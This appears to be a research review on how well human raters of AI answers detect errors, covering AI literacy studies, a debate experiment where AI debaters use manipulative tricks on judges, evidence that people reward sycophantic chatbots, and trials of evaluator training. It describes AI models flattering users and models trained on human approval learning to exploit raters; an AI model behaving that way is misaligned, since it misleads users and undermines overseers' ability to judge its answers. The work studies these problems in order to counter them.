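People who know how language models work should know that they make things up, but it is less clear whether they catch more errors. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, measured knowledge of AI with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions and asked people how willing they were to use it. Those who knew more were usually less willing, though most people polled beforehand expected the opposite. In the individual-level studies of general use, the implied correlations between knowledge and willingness range from about −.07 to −.32.

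The people who scored higher rated AI as more capable and feared it less, but were less likely to see it as magical. Tully and colleagues argue that this sense of magic draws people to AI. People who knew less about AI preferred it more for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humor. In an experiment with 1,006 people, this pattern reversed for tasks that don't, such as those that rely on logic or calculation.

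An evaluator who knows about AI might therefore judge a chatbot's poem more harshly and its arithmetic more leniently. But Tully and colleagues measured whether people wanted to use AI, not whether they noticed its mistakes. Wanting to use AI is closer to trusting it, and people who trust it more tend to accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing error detection in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. They had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. Participants got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5 right. People who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5, while ChatGPT alone got 13.7, slightly more than the participants it helped.

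Participants also rated their confidence after each problem. It averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, so it did little to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. People who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly were no better at telling the two apart. They didn't score higher on the test either (r = −.06), but they overestimated their scores more (r = .21), by about 0.8 extra problems for someone one standard deviation above average.

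The effect is small, and Fernandes and colleagues asked about AI knowledge after the test, when people who thought they had done well may have felt more expert. They also relied on self-ratings, whereas Tully and colleagues used tests. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that self-ratings of AI knowledge predicted neither how students handled a language model's help on a science task nor how well they performed.

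General knowledge of AI may matter less than knowing how often a particular model is wrong about a particular kind of question. Recchia and colleagues waited until after question 149 to tell their doctors that GPT-4 had gotten only 20% of the medical questions right. The first reviewer, who worked on all 319 questions, then agreed with GPT-4 less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and matched the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%), but still accepted at least close to half of the wrong answers. The second reviewers didn't change. The researchers didn't assign the warning at random, so the later questions may also have been easier.

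### Knowing the trick

Knowing that a long or jargon-filled argument can seem stronger than it is might protect an evaluator. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* with 369 people and four detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Participants read the debate but not the story, then chose whom to believe. They earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the culprit.

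In most debates, one side used one of four tricks. It kept returning to the facts in its opening statement to frame everything that followed (anchoring), used legal or forensic jargon that added nothing, relied on a fallacy such as a false dilemma, or argued at greater length. For each trick, the side making the true accusation used it in half of these debates and the side making the false one used it in the other half. This let the researchers separate the effect of the trick from the strength of the case.

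Let α be a judge's general leaning towards the first speaker and β the pull of a trick, both on the log-odds scale. The average shift towards the side using the trick is then

Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. A judge would therefore side with the first speaker 69% of the time when that speaker used a trick and 52% of the time when the opponent did. Half the difference is 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but the experiment was too small to confirm an effect for any single trick.

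The researchers used only manipulated debates that moved at least one of six language models towards the trick and none away from it, so a typical use of jargon might have less effect on people. But a model trained on judges' verdicts could find tricks that work better than these.

Familiarity with the trick had no measurable effect on whether people sided with the debater who used it (odds ratio 1.00 per step on a seven-point scale, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14). Across the full scale, that interval runs from less than half the odds to more than double, so a useful benefit is still possible. People who said they knew detective stories well were right less often than those who didn't (42% compared with 58%), but this was one of several such tests and the result was barely significant (p = .048). Experience of judging or taking part in debates didn't reliably help either. The 107 most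 confident people were right less than half the time.

All of these measures are self-ratings, and the task gave judges little chance to show skill. They were right about 52% of the time overall, barely better than chance. They couldn't read the story or question the debaters, so even a skilled judge may have had no way to tell who was right. The same people might have done much better if they could have checked the story.

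Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story had only one speaking order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and one pair may have been easier.

Recognizing a trick during a debate seems more likely to protect judges than having heard of it before. After giving their verdicts, judges said which side had seemed more biased. The 88 who correctly named the manipulated side had followed it 47.7% of the time, compared with 63.2% for everyone else who saw a manipulated debate. They may have noticed the trick and discounted it. They may also have called a debater biased because they had already decided against that debater, which would produce the same difference even if nobody noticed the trick. The second explanation is plausible because judges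 were poor at detecting bias, with 55% reporting some in manipulated debates and 49% in debates without manipulation.

The 88 people who spotted the trick were also no more accurate, with 52.3% choosing the culprit compared with 51.2% of the others. This follows from the design, since discounting a trick leads to the wrong verdict when the debater using it is right. In real training, tricks might appear mostly in support of wrong answers, because a good argument makes them less necessary. If the side using the trick were wrong 80% of the time and people agreed with that side at the same rates as here, those who spotted the trick would be right about 51% of the time and the rest about 42%.

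Accuracy depended more on which evidence the judges used. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of that advantage came from a story about a stolen necklace, in which 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks, identified the thief, but only four of the other 16 did. Many of those 16 suspected a colonel whose pockets were large enough to hide the necklace. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence were right slightly less often than the rest.

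## Who rewards answers that flatter or agree with them?

Searching for sources and testing programs help evaluators who are looking for mistakes, but a sycophantic answer gives them much less reason to look because it matches what they already believe or want to hear. Myside bias is therefore a bigger worry here than poor discernment. People who are good at telling right answers from wrong ones may still judge answers that agree with them leniently, just as partisan bias in judging headlines was almost unrelated to discernment.

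Myside bias cut the hypothetical evaluator's rate of correct choices from 78% to 64%. To return to 78%, the evaluator's discernment would have to rise from 1.10 to about 1.7, an increase nearly as large as the gap between people with high and low CRT scores in the experiments on false news.

Researchers have not yet shown that any trait predicts who rewards sycophancy. Many people seem to like some agreement, and the few tests comparing people by personality, age, gender and experience with AI have found no reliable differences in how much they like it.

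### Agreement in preference data

The best-known early evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. They found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, then examined existing data on which answers people preferred. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Shapira and colleagues report that this was true even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. So evaluators tended to prefer agreement when other things were equal, but we can't tell from this alone how often they chose a false answer that agreed with the user over a true one that didn't.

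*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that people only slightly favor answers that validate them. In three sets of human comparisons (Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment), preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true. In Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, preferred answers were slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree when they shouldn't have. In Community Alignment, there was almost no difference.

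Training could amplify even a small preference for agreeable answers. If evaluators preferred the agreeable answer 52% of the time, a model that initially gave agreeable answers half the time would give them 60% of the time after training with β at 5.

### When is agreement a mistake?

If a user believes that Nice is the capital of France and the model agrees, an evaluator who accepts the answer has made an error. But people also ask chatbots whether they treated a friend badly, and those questions have no gold label.

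*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' judgments with public opinion on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and ask others who was at fault. Across 2,000 posts where the verdict went against the poster, 11 models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. When one poster had left bags of trash hanging on a tree because the park had no bins, GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

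The forum's verdict is a sensible benchmark, but it is a moral opinion based on one side of the story, so an evaluator who disagrees with it hasn't necessarily been fooled. Some evaluators may also reward sympathy because they think the user needs it.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about the user's judgments and feelings. It also cites older experiments in which people liked flattery from a computer even when they knew it was insincere. If that applies to chatbots, an evaluator may recognize flattery and reward it anyway.

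### How much do people prefer validation?

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments on personal disputes. In the first, 804 people read one of four Reddit posts, imagined that they had written it, and read an AI reply that either defended or blamed them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to treat each participant's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

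In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher and their own likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. They also trusted the model more, became more convinced that they had been in the right, and were less willing to apologize or make amends.

The nine percent difference could matter a lot in training. In the second experiment, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, and the confidence interval implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. A randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would then be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other chatbot about 59% of the time. If evaluators comparing two answers had the same preference, training with β at 5 would turn an even split into about 86% sycophantic answers. This conversion is rough because each participant rated only one kind of reply instead of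 choosing between the two.

The comparison was also lopsided because the alternative to the flattering chatbot blamed the user instead of weighing both sides. In the second experiment, nobody knew whether the participant had been at fault, so some of the low ratings may have been fair.

The effect of sycophancy also depended on tone. In the first experiment, half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half were impersonal. Sycophancy raised people's willingness to use the model again by 0.83 points when the reply was impersonal, but by only 0.26 when it was friendly. Part of the apparent preference for agreement may be a dislike of impersonal criticism.

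In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 Americans to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Participants didn't know which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming version, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

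People who chose the flattering version were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Many of the participants who chose flattery therefore probably weren't fooled about the quality of the advice and wanted to feel understood. But a company that treated their choices as judgments of which answer was best would still train its model to flatter.

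The sycophantic version's appeal lasted throughout a separate three-week experiment, in which people discussed personal topics with one of the three versions in up to 12 sessions. Those who used the sycophantic version consistently found it more helpful than the other groups found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood by it.

### Does more flattery earn more approval?

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one version and rated it on five-point scales. In a separate test, Naveed and Fain measured how often each version gave the correct answer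 after a simulated user kept pushing for a different one.

| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Respect, compared with the accuracy-first version | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the accuracy-first version least. The strongly sycophantic version gave up almost all its correct answers under pressure, but people liked it no more than the default.

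The accuracy test and the ratings came from different tasks, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The policy discussions were about opinions, and participants had few clear errors to catch. The accuracy-first version also had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and be brief, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

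Extra flattery can make people like a model less. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI model before deciding. The ordinary version was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less keen to use it again (p < .10).

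These results are compatible if people want roughly as much agreement as ordinary models already give them. They would then rate a model that challenges them lower, but would not rate a more flattering one higher. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level of agreement users like best. The subject probably matters too. Someone deciding how to invest has a reason to want information, while someone describing a fight with a friend may mostly want sympathy.

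### Do any traits predict the preference?

In the most thorough test, Cheng and colleagues measured age, gender, race, attitudes to AI, knowledge and use of AI, and the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Some people gave higher ratings overall. People who scored one point higher on the scale of attitudes to AI rated response quality about 0.3 points higher, and those who scored one point higher in agreeableness rated it about 0.16 points higher. Men rated quality lower than women did in the first experiment, but the difference was not clear in the second. These differences matter little when an evaluator compares two answers.

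Cheng and colleagues found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of the traits they tested changed the effect of sycophancy on perceived quality, trust or willingness to return.

Their published figures imply about 170 of these tests across the two experiments. If no trait mattered, chance alone would produce about nine results with p below .05, and they found seven. None of the seven appeared for the same trait and rating in both experiments. There was faint evidence that more agreeable people had a smaller preference for sycophancy and more conscientious people a larger one, but on different ratings each time. Another team could retest these patterns, but the evidence doesn't justify using them in hiring.

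One result survived the correction, but it concerned influence, not approval. In the first experiment, sycophantic replies did more to convince people with positive attitudes to AI that they were in the right. The live experiment didn't clearly confirm this (p = .08).

These null results make a very large effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest one. The personality questionnaire had only ten questions, two per trait. In the first experiment, the standard error for conscientiousness was about 0.15 points of perceived quality. A trait that changed the preference by 0.2 points, almost half the average preference, would usually have gone undetected.

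Ibrahim and colleagues also found that how often people used AI didn't change how they rated the support they got from the sycophantic version. In the three-week experiment, agreeableness, earlier trust in AI and the strength of people's social networks didn't change the main effects, though most of those effects concerned relationships and self-image, not ratings of answers. When people chose among three versions, neither the topic nor the order of the conversations affected their choice. The planned analyses of that choice didn't cover personality or age, so it remains unclear what distinguished the 45% who chose a neutral or challenging assistant.

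Naveed and Fain collected data on age, sex and AI use, but their main analysis adjusted for other variables, such as participants' initial opinions and confidence. It therefore doesn't show whether, for example, experienced AI users were more tolerant of disagreement.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice from AI generally pulled people away from their initial leaning, and did so more for those who used AI at least weekly (p = .02). Regular users may have learned to discount the flattery. But the result is about people's decisions, and someone who discounts flattery when deciding can still rate it highly.

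The only positive lead comes from *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which reports a stronger preference in "low-openness interactions" for answers that validate the user. Because this finding is about interactions, it doesn't establish that a personality test could identify evaluators who prefer such answers. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, openness as a personality trait didn't reliably change the preference.

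Cheng and colleagues didn't test cognitive reflection, actively open-minded thinking or myside bias. Myside bias is the most obvious candidate predictor, since it is nearly the same thing as a preference for agreeable answers. The other two look less promising, because neither reliably predicted myside bias when Hubeny and colleagues studied judgments of news and vaccine claims.

### Are hired raters exposed to flattery at all?

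In most of these experiments, people rated replies addressed to them, but a hired rater may judge a conversation between a model and a stranger. Du and colleagues point out that AI flattery usually happens in private, with no bystanders to form their own opinion of it. A rater who reads the conversation later is a bystander and has less reason to enjoy the compliments.

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why a rater might still reward agreement. The rater may think the agreeable answer is kinder to the user, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the belief and favor an answer that confirms it. The second reason should apply most strongly when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent rating does.

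A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose users state a false belief in their prompts, only 30% of independent raters share it, and everyone has a discernment of 1.10 and a myside bias of 0.59. Users rating their own conversations would choose the correct answer 64% of the time, as would the independent raters who share the false belief. The other independent raters would choose it 88% of the time because their bias favors the correct answer, bringing the average for all independent raters to about 81%. Their advantage over users would disappear if nearly everyone held the same false belief.

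*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), by Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, provides some evidence on how onlookers rate flattering chatbots. In two experiments with 586 people in total, each participant read a conversation between a user and a chatbot instructed either to flatter the user or to challenge the user's views. Participants then rated the chatbot's behavior, how much they trusted it and the quality of its information. The table shows how these ratings correlated in the two experiments.

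| How the chatbot seemed | Trust | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic overall | −.08 / −.11 | −.11 / −.11 |
| Agreeing uncritically | −.01 / .02 | −.08 / .00 |
| Flattering and eager to please | −.26 / −.34 | −.27 / −.33 |
| Excited about the conversation | .24 / .25 | .26 / .26 |

Onlookers who thought the chatbot was sycophantic didn't trust it more or think its information was better. They tended to give lower ratings for obvious flattery, but not for uncritical agreement. A model trained on such ratings might learn to avoid obvious flattery without learning to disagree. It might also learn to sound enthusiastic, because enthusiasm was associated with higher ratings.

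These correlations are between impressions from the same person, so someone who disliked a chatbot for another reason may also have called it sycophantic. The paper also reports that sycophancy was related to agreeableness, but participants were rating the chatbot's agreeableness, not their own.

Onlookers may lose their detachment if they put themselves in the user's place. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked participants to read about a stranger's dispute and imagine it was their own. These participants preferred the sycophantic reply by 0.42 points, almost as much as people discussing their own conflicts did.

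When a company trains on ratings from ordinary users, the evaluator is also the person being flattered. The same is true on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. Even there, preferred answers were only slightly more likely to contain inappropriate agreement, perhaps because many users don't state a belief in their prompts.

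## Can evaluators be trained to resist?

A company that can't find enough people who are hard to fool could try training the people it has. Most of the relevant experiments tested training against false news, and the training usually makes people accept fewer false claims. It is less clear whether people get better at telling true from false or just reject more of everything. The difference matters when evaluators compare two answers, because being stricter about what they accept doesn't change which answer looks better.

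Practice with feedback on each judgment has given the most encouraging results, while less evidence supports general lessons about manipulation or AI. But this evidence comes from news readers and doctors. No published trial appears to have compared paid raters trained on deceptive or sycophantic answers with untrained ones.

### Learning the tricks in advance

The best-known method is inoculation, named after vaccination. People see weakened examples of manipulation, with an explanation of their flaws, in the hope that they will recognize real manipulation later. In the online game Bad News, players spend about 15 minutes building a fake news empire and learn six techniques, such as stirring up emotions, spreading conspiracy theories and impersonating others. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, presented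 the game as a way to build resistance. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, compared it with Tetris and concluded that it worked.

Participants rated the reliability of social media posts before and after playing, and players trusted false posts less afterwards. But Basol and colleagues used 18 false posts and only three true ones, so it was hard to tell whether players had also come to trust true posts less.

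Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19, and found that the games mostly made people stricter. Players' threshold rose by 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for non-players (p = .01). They measured discernment by the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on how strict people are. Discernment rose by 0.17 standard deviations among players and 0.09 among non-players, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .61).

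Roozenbeek and van der Linden pointed out that ratings of false posts changed much more than ratings of true ones. A stricter threshold for accepting posts can produce this pattern without any improvement in discernment. Suppose someone accepts 95% of true posts and 50% of false ones, then raises their threshold by half a standard deviation. They now accept about 87% of the true posts and 31% of the false ones. False acceptances have fallen by 19 percentage points and true acceptances by only 8, yet discernment (d′) is about 1.64 both times. The same problem can affect the results of the many researchers who still measure discernment by subtracting the average rating of false claims from the average rating of true ones.

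In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of Canadian psychology students repeated Basol and colleagues' experiment with 353 participants and more true posts. Players' belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations, and their belief in true posts fell by 0.51. They didn't get better at telling true posts from false ones, and the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on this ability than if it had one.

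Even the extra strictness may not last. In one of the experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed, it had disappeared nine weeks after the game. In another it lasted 13 weeks, but those participants had taken several tests in between.

### Why researchers still disagree

Supporters of inoculation have since responded with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. One of the researchers, van der Linden, helped create Bad News.

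*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reports nearly the opposite from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter without improving their discernment, while paying them for accuracy did improve it. Pfänder and Altay (2025), working on another analysis, concluded in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* that it was not yet clear whether such training improves discernment or only makes people more skeptical.

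Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments in the favorable analysis came from the same research group. If they share a flaw, having 33 of them doesn't help much. For example, Stafford suggests that the false items might have had clear but unrealistic signs of being false.

In two of the Bad News experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed, the original researchers wrote the false posts themselves, three for each of the six techniques in the game. People who had learned the techniques could do better on such a test without getting better at spotting false claims that don't use them. Both sides might therefore be partly right, if inoculation improves discernment on some materials and not on others.

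This would be a serious limitation for evaluators. If they learn to reject six kinds of manipulation, a model trained on their verdicts will get more reward for wrong answers that avoid all six. In the debates about detective stories, familiarity with a trick didn't measurably protect people even when the debater used that trick.

### A playbook of persuasion

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to find out which techniques are worth teaching. They used a language model to label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, in 51 languages, and sorted the labels into 48 strategies and 13 broader groups. Appeals to emotion and to authority each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories, fear and invented information tended to appear together.

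Guo and colleagues turned these findings into a briefing and added a reminder that a claim isn't false just because it uses a persuasive strategy. They randomly assigned 749 American adults to get the full briefing, the strategies without the reminder, the reminder alone, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. People who learned the strategies also practiced identifying them in three claims and got feedback. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were, seven true and 13 false, from 1 to 7.

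The researchers tested the same briefings on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and asked it to answer as various simulated Americans. The table shows the effect of the full briefing compared with no briefing.

| | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in true claims | No change | +0.66 |
| Belief in false claims | −0.23 | −0.62 |
| Gap between true and false claims | +0.23 (no clear effect) | +1.29 |
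| Chance of rating a true claim above a false one | 76% → 80% | 68% → about 81% |

For people, the main planned test found no clear improvement (p = .39). The last row is more relevant to evaluators who compare two answers, and it shows an improvement that was just significant before any correction for multiple tests (p = .047). If that improvement is real, people would make about four more correct choices per 100 comparisons. Their d′ would rise from about 1.0 to 1.2, an increase of less than a third of the gap between people with high and low CRT scores in the pooled experiments on false news.

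Unlike the players of Bad News, people who got the briefing didn't become more suspicious of true claims. They also seemed to benefit more on unfamiliar topics, where the gap between true and false claims grew by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. This is encouraging, because evaluators often judge claims they know little about. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing may have influenced what they reported. People who had to learn the strategies were also less likely to finish the experiment (85% did, compared with 92% of the others), so those who did may have been unusually motivated.

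The reminder may be an important part of the briefing. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, was taught the strategies without it, its belief rating for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating for false ones didn't fall. People showed no such harm. Guo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues (2024) in which inoculation against emotional language improved people's discernment only when combined with a prompt to think about accuracy.

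But the improvement might not carry over to a company's evaluators. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims in the experiment, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. The briefing may have worked partly by helping people and models notice the difference in style. An evaluator usually sees correct and wrong answers from the same model, so that clue would be missing.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the playbook could help someone write more convincing falsehoods. They generated 2,000 false claims about 20 recent events, some with the playbook's guidance and some without. Simulated evaluators without a briefing gave the unguided claims an average rating of 2.68 and the most convincing guided ones 2.94. Giving the evaluators the full briefing lowered the rating of those guided claims to about 2.36, more than canceling the advantage from the playbook.

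No people took part in this test, and it included only false claims, so it can't distinguish better discernment from general suspicion. It was also easier for the evaluators than RLHF would be. The generator had the playbook but didn't learn from the briefed evaluators' verdicts, whereas a model in RLHF would learn which wrong answers evaluators still accepted.

### Teaching people to check sources

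Teaching evaluators to look things up could work better than teaching them to recognize tricks. Lateral reading worked well for the fact-checkers studied by Wineburg and McGrew, but they were experienced professionals, so their success doesn't show that a short course would teach other people the same skill.

Experiments with simpler media literacy lessons have had mixed results. Guo and colleagues cite one study in which such lessons helped people in the United States and India tell mainstream news from false news (Guess et al., 2020) and another in which they increased skepticism (Hoes et al., 2024). A list of tips may leave readers with only a vague sense that they should be careful. Lateral reading gives them new evidence, which can raise their confidence in true claims and lower it in false ones.

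However, evaluators who check sources can be fooled by a source that seems to agree with the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with 71% accuracy on their own and 83% with advice from a language model. They also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer.

| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
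|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after being wrong alone | 34% | 77% |
| Gave up a correct answer after wrong advice | 8% | 65% |

If we treat these as acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice, a supporting source lowered the physicians' threshold from about 0.9 to −0.6 and their discernment from about 1.0 to 0.35. These figures are rough because the physicians were wrong on their own in one row and right on their own in the other, and the researchers didn't assign supporting sources at random. Still, the results are a reason not to teach people only to check whether a citation matches the answer. Evaluators would also need to learn to check whether the source is reliable and what other sources say, and they would need enough time to do so.

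### Teaching people about AI's mistakes

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested how doctors trained in AI literacy dealt with wrong advice. The 44 physicians had received 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

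Physicians who got only error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who got some flawed ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Only half of the second group's cases had errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the difference in first-choice accuracy on the cases with errors was probably about 29 percentage points. It would be about 37 points after the researchers' statistical adjustments. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

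The training didn't make these physicians immune to wrong advice. But every physician in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The comparison also overstates how much the errors misled physicians, because the other group received correct advice. Even physicians who ignored the flawed recommendations would have lacked that help.

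More specific warnings may be more useful than a general course. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians were told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and for each recommendation they saw a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating generated by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

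This is closer to a second opinion than to training. The physicians may have learned nothing that would help them once the traffic-light ratings were gone, and the trial can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the benchmark score. The benchmark score alone may have little effect. When Recchia and colleagues told their doctors how often GPT-4 was wrong, the second reviewers' agreement with it didn't change.

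### Practice with feedback

In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether practice could fix general suspicion. They added a short exercise to the end of Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square. Players judged four or five headlines and learned after each one whether they had been right. Players who called a true headline misleading got a warning not to be too skeptical. The table shows how ratings changed from before to after the game, in standard deviations.

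| | False posts | True posts | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square without feedback | −0.46 | −0.32 | +0.02 (no clear effect) |
| Harmony Square with feedback | −0.16 | +0.57 | +0.57 |
| Bad News without feedback | −0.32 | −0.19 | +0.07 |
| Bad News with feedback | −0.24 | +0.15 | +0.30 |

Without feedback, players trusted both true and false posts less, but with feedback they trusted false posts less and true posts more. The exercise helped mainly by reducing doubt about true posts, which a lesson about manipulation is unlikely to do.

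The people in these comparisons played the games in different weeks, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The benefit was also smaller when Leder and colleagues measured discernment by the area under the curve. It was 0.39 standard deviations for Harmony Square and 0.06 for Bad News.

Two randomized experiments provide stronger evidence. Participants played the game Bad News, then judged 12 posts with or without feedback. A week later, everyone rated 12 different posts, which they had also rated before the game but never received feedback on. In the second experiment, people who had been told only whether each judgment was right rated false posts 0.35 standard deviations lower than the group without feedback, and true posts 0.47 higher, after adjusting for earlier ratings.

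Some participants in that experiment also practiced naming the manipulation technique in each post. They did no better than people who got simple feedback, and on false posts their advantage over the group without feedback could be due to chance. Learning which of their judgments were wrong seems to have helped participants more than learning to name the techniques.

The biggest effects came from feedback that showed the most extreme rating as the correct one. But that feedback may have taught people to use the ends of the scale. Someone who changes every 3 to a 1 and every 5 to a 7 will show a larger gap between true and false posts without ranking them any better, and would still make the same choices between two answers. Each test also included only three true posts.

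Leder and colleagues didn't test feedback without a game, and they describe earlier research on it as mixed. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* found no significant effect of feedback in its combined data. Shaw and Nave found that people given AI advice showed better discernment when they got both feedback and payment, but they didn't test the two separately.

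There is still good reason to expect feedback to help in a way that general advice can't, because most warning signs also appear in true claims and people need to know how much weight to give them. Appeals to emotion appeared in about 65% of the claims that Guo and colleagues studied, most of which were false or misleading. If they also appear in 50% of true claims, and half of all claims are true, then noticing one should raise the probability that a claim is false from 50% to only about 57%. Someone who has just learned that emotional appeals are a mark of misinformation will probably react much more strongly than that, but feedback shows them how often the sign is misleading.

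An evaluator has the same problem with confident wording, technical terms and citations, since correct answers contain them too. With enough feedback on real answers, the evaluator might learn which of these signs help tell a particular model's correct answers from its wrong ones, and how often that model is wrong.

### What to do without an answer key

A company could test this on its own raters fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign them to practice with feedback, a general lesson or no training, then ask them to compare correct and wrong answers from the same model. If training raised the share of correct choices from 76% to 80%, as the playbook may have done, the company would need about 1,700 comparisons from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. In practice it would need somewhat more, because judgments by the same person tend to be similar.

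Such a trial could include sycophantic answers to factual questions, such as one that agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Training raters on personal disputes would be harder, because the company would first have to decide how much sympathy is too much.

The bigger difficulty is that feedback requires reliable labels. Companies have these for questions with known answers, but they most need good evaluators for questions that nobody can easily settle. People who label answers to those questions may themselves be fooled by convincing wrong ones. If they accept 40% of the convincing wrong answers, a trainee who correctly rejects one will be told 40% of the time that they made a mistake. Trainees would then learn to be fooled by the same things as the labelers.

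One way around this is to plant errors in answers that experts have already checked, as Recchia and colleagues did with computer programs. The company then knows what is wrong, even if the evaluator finds the question very hard. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model learns to make when trained on human approval, so practice on them might not be enough.

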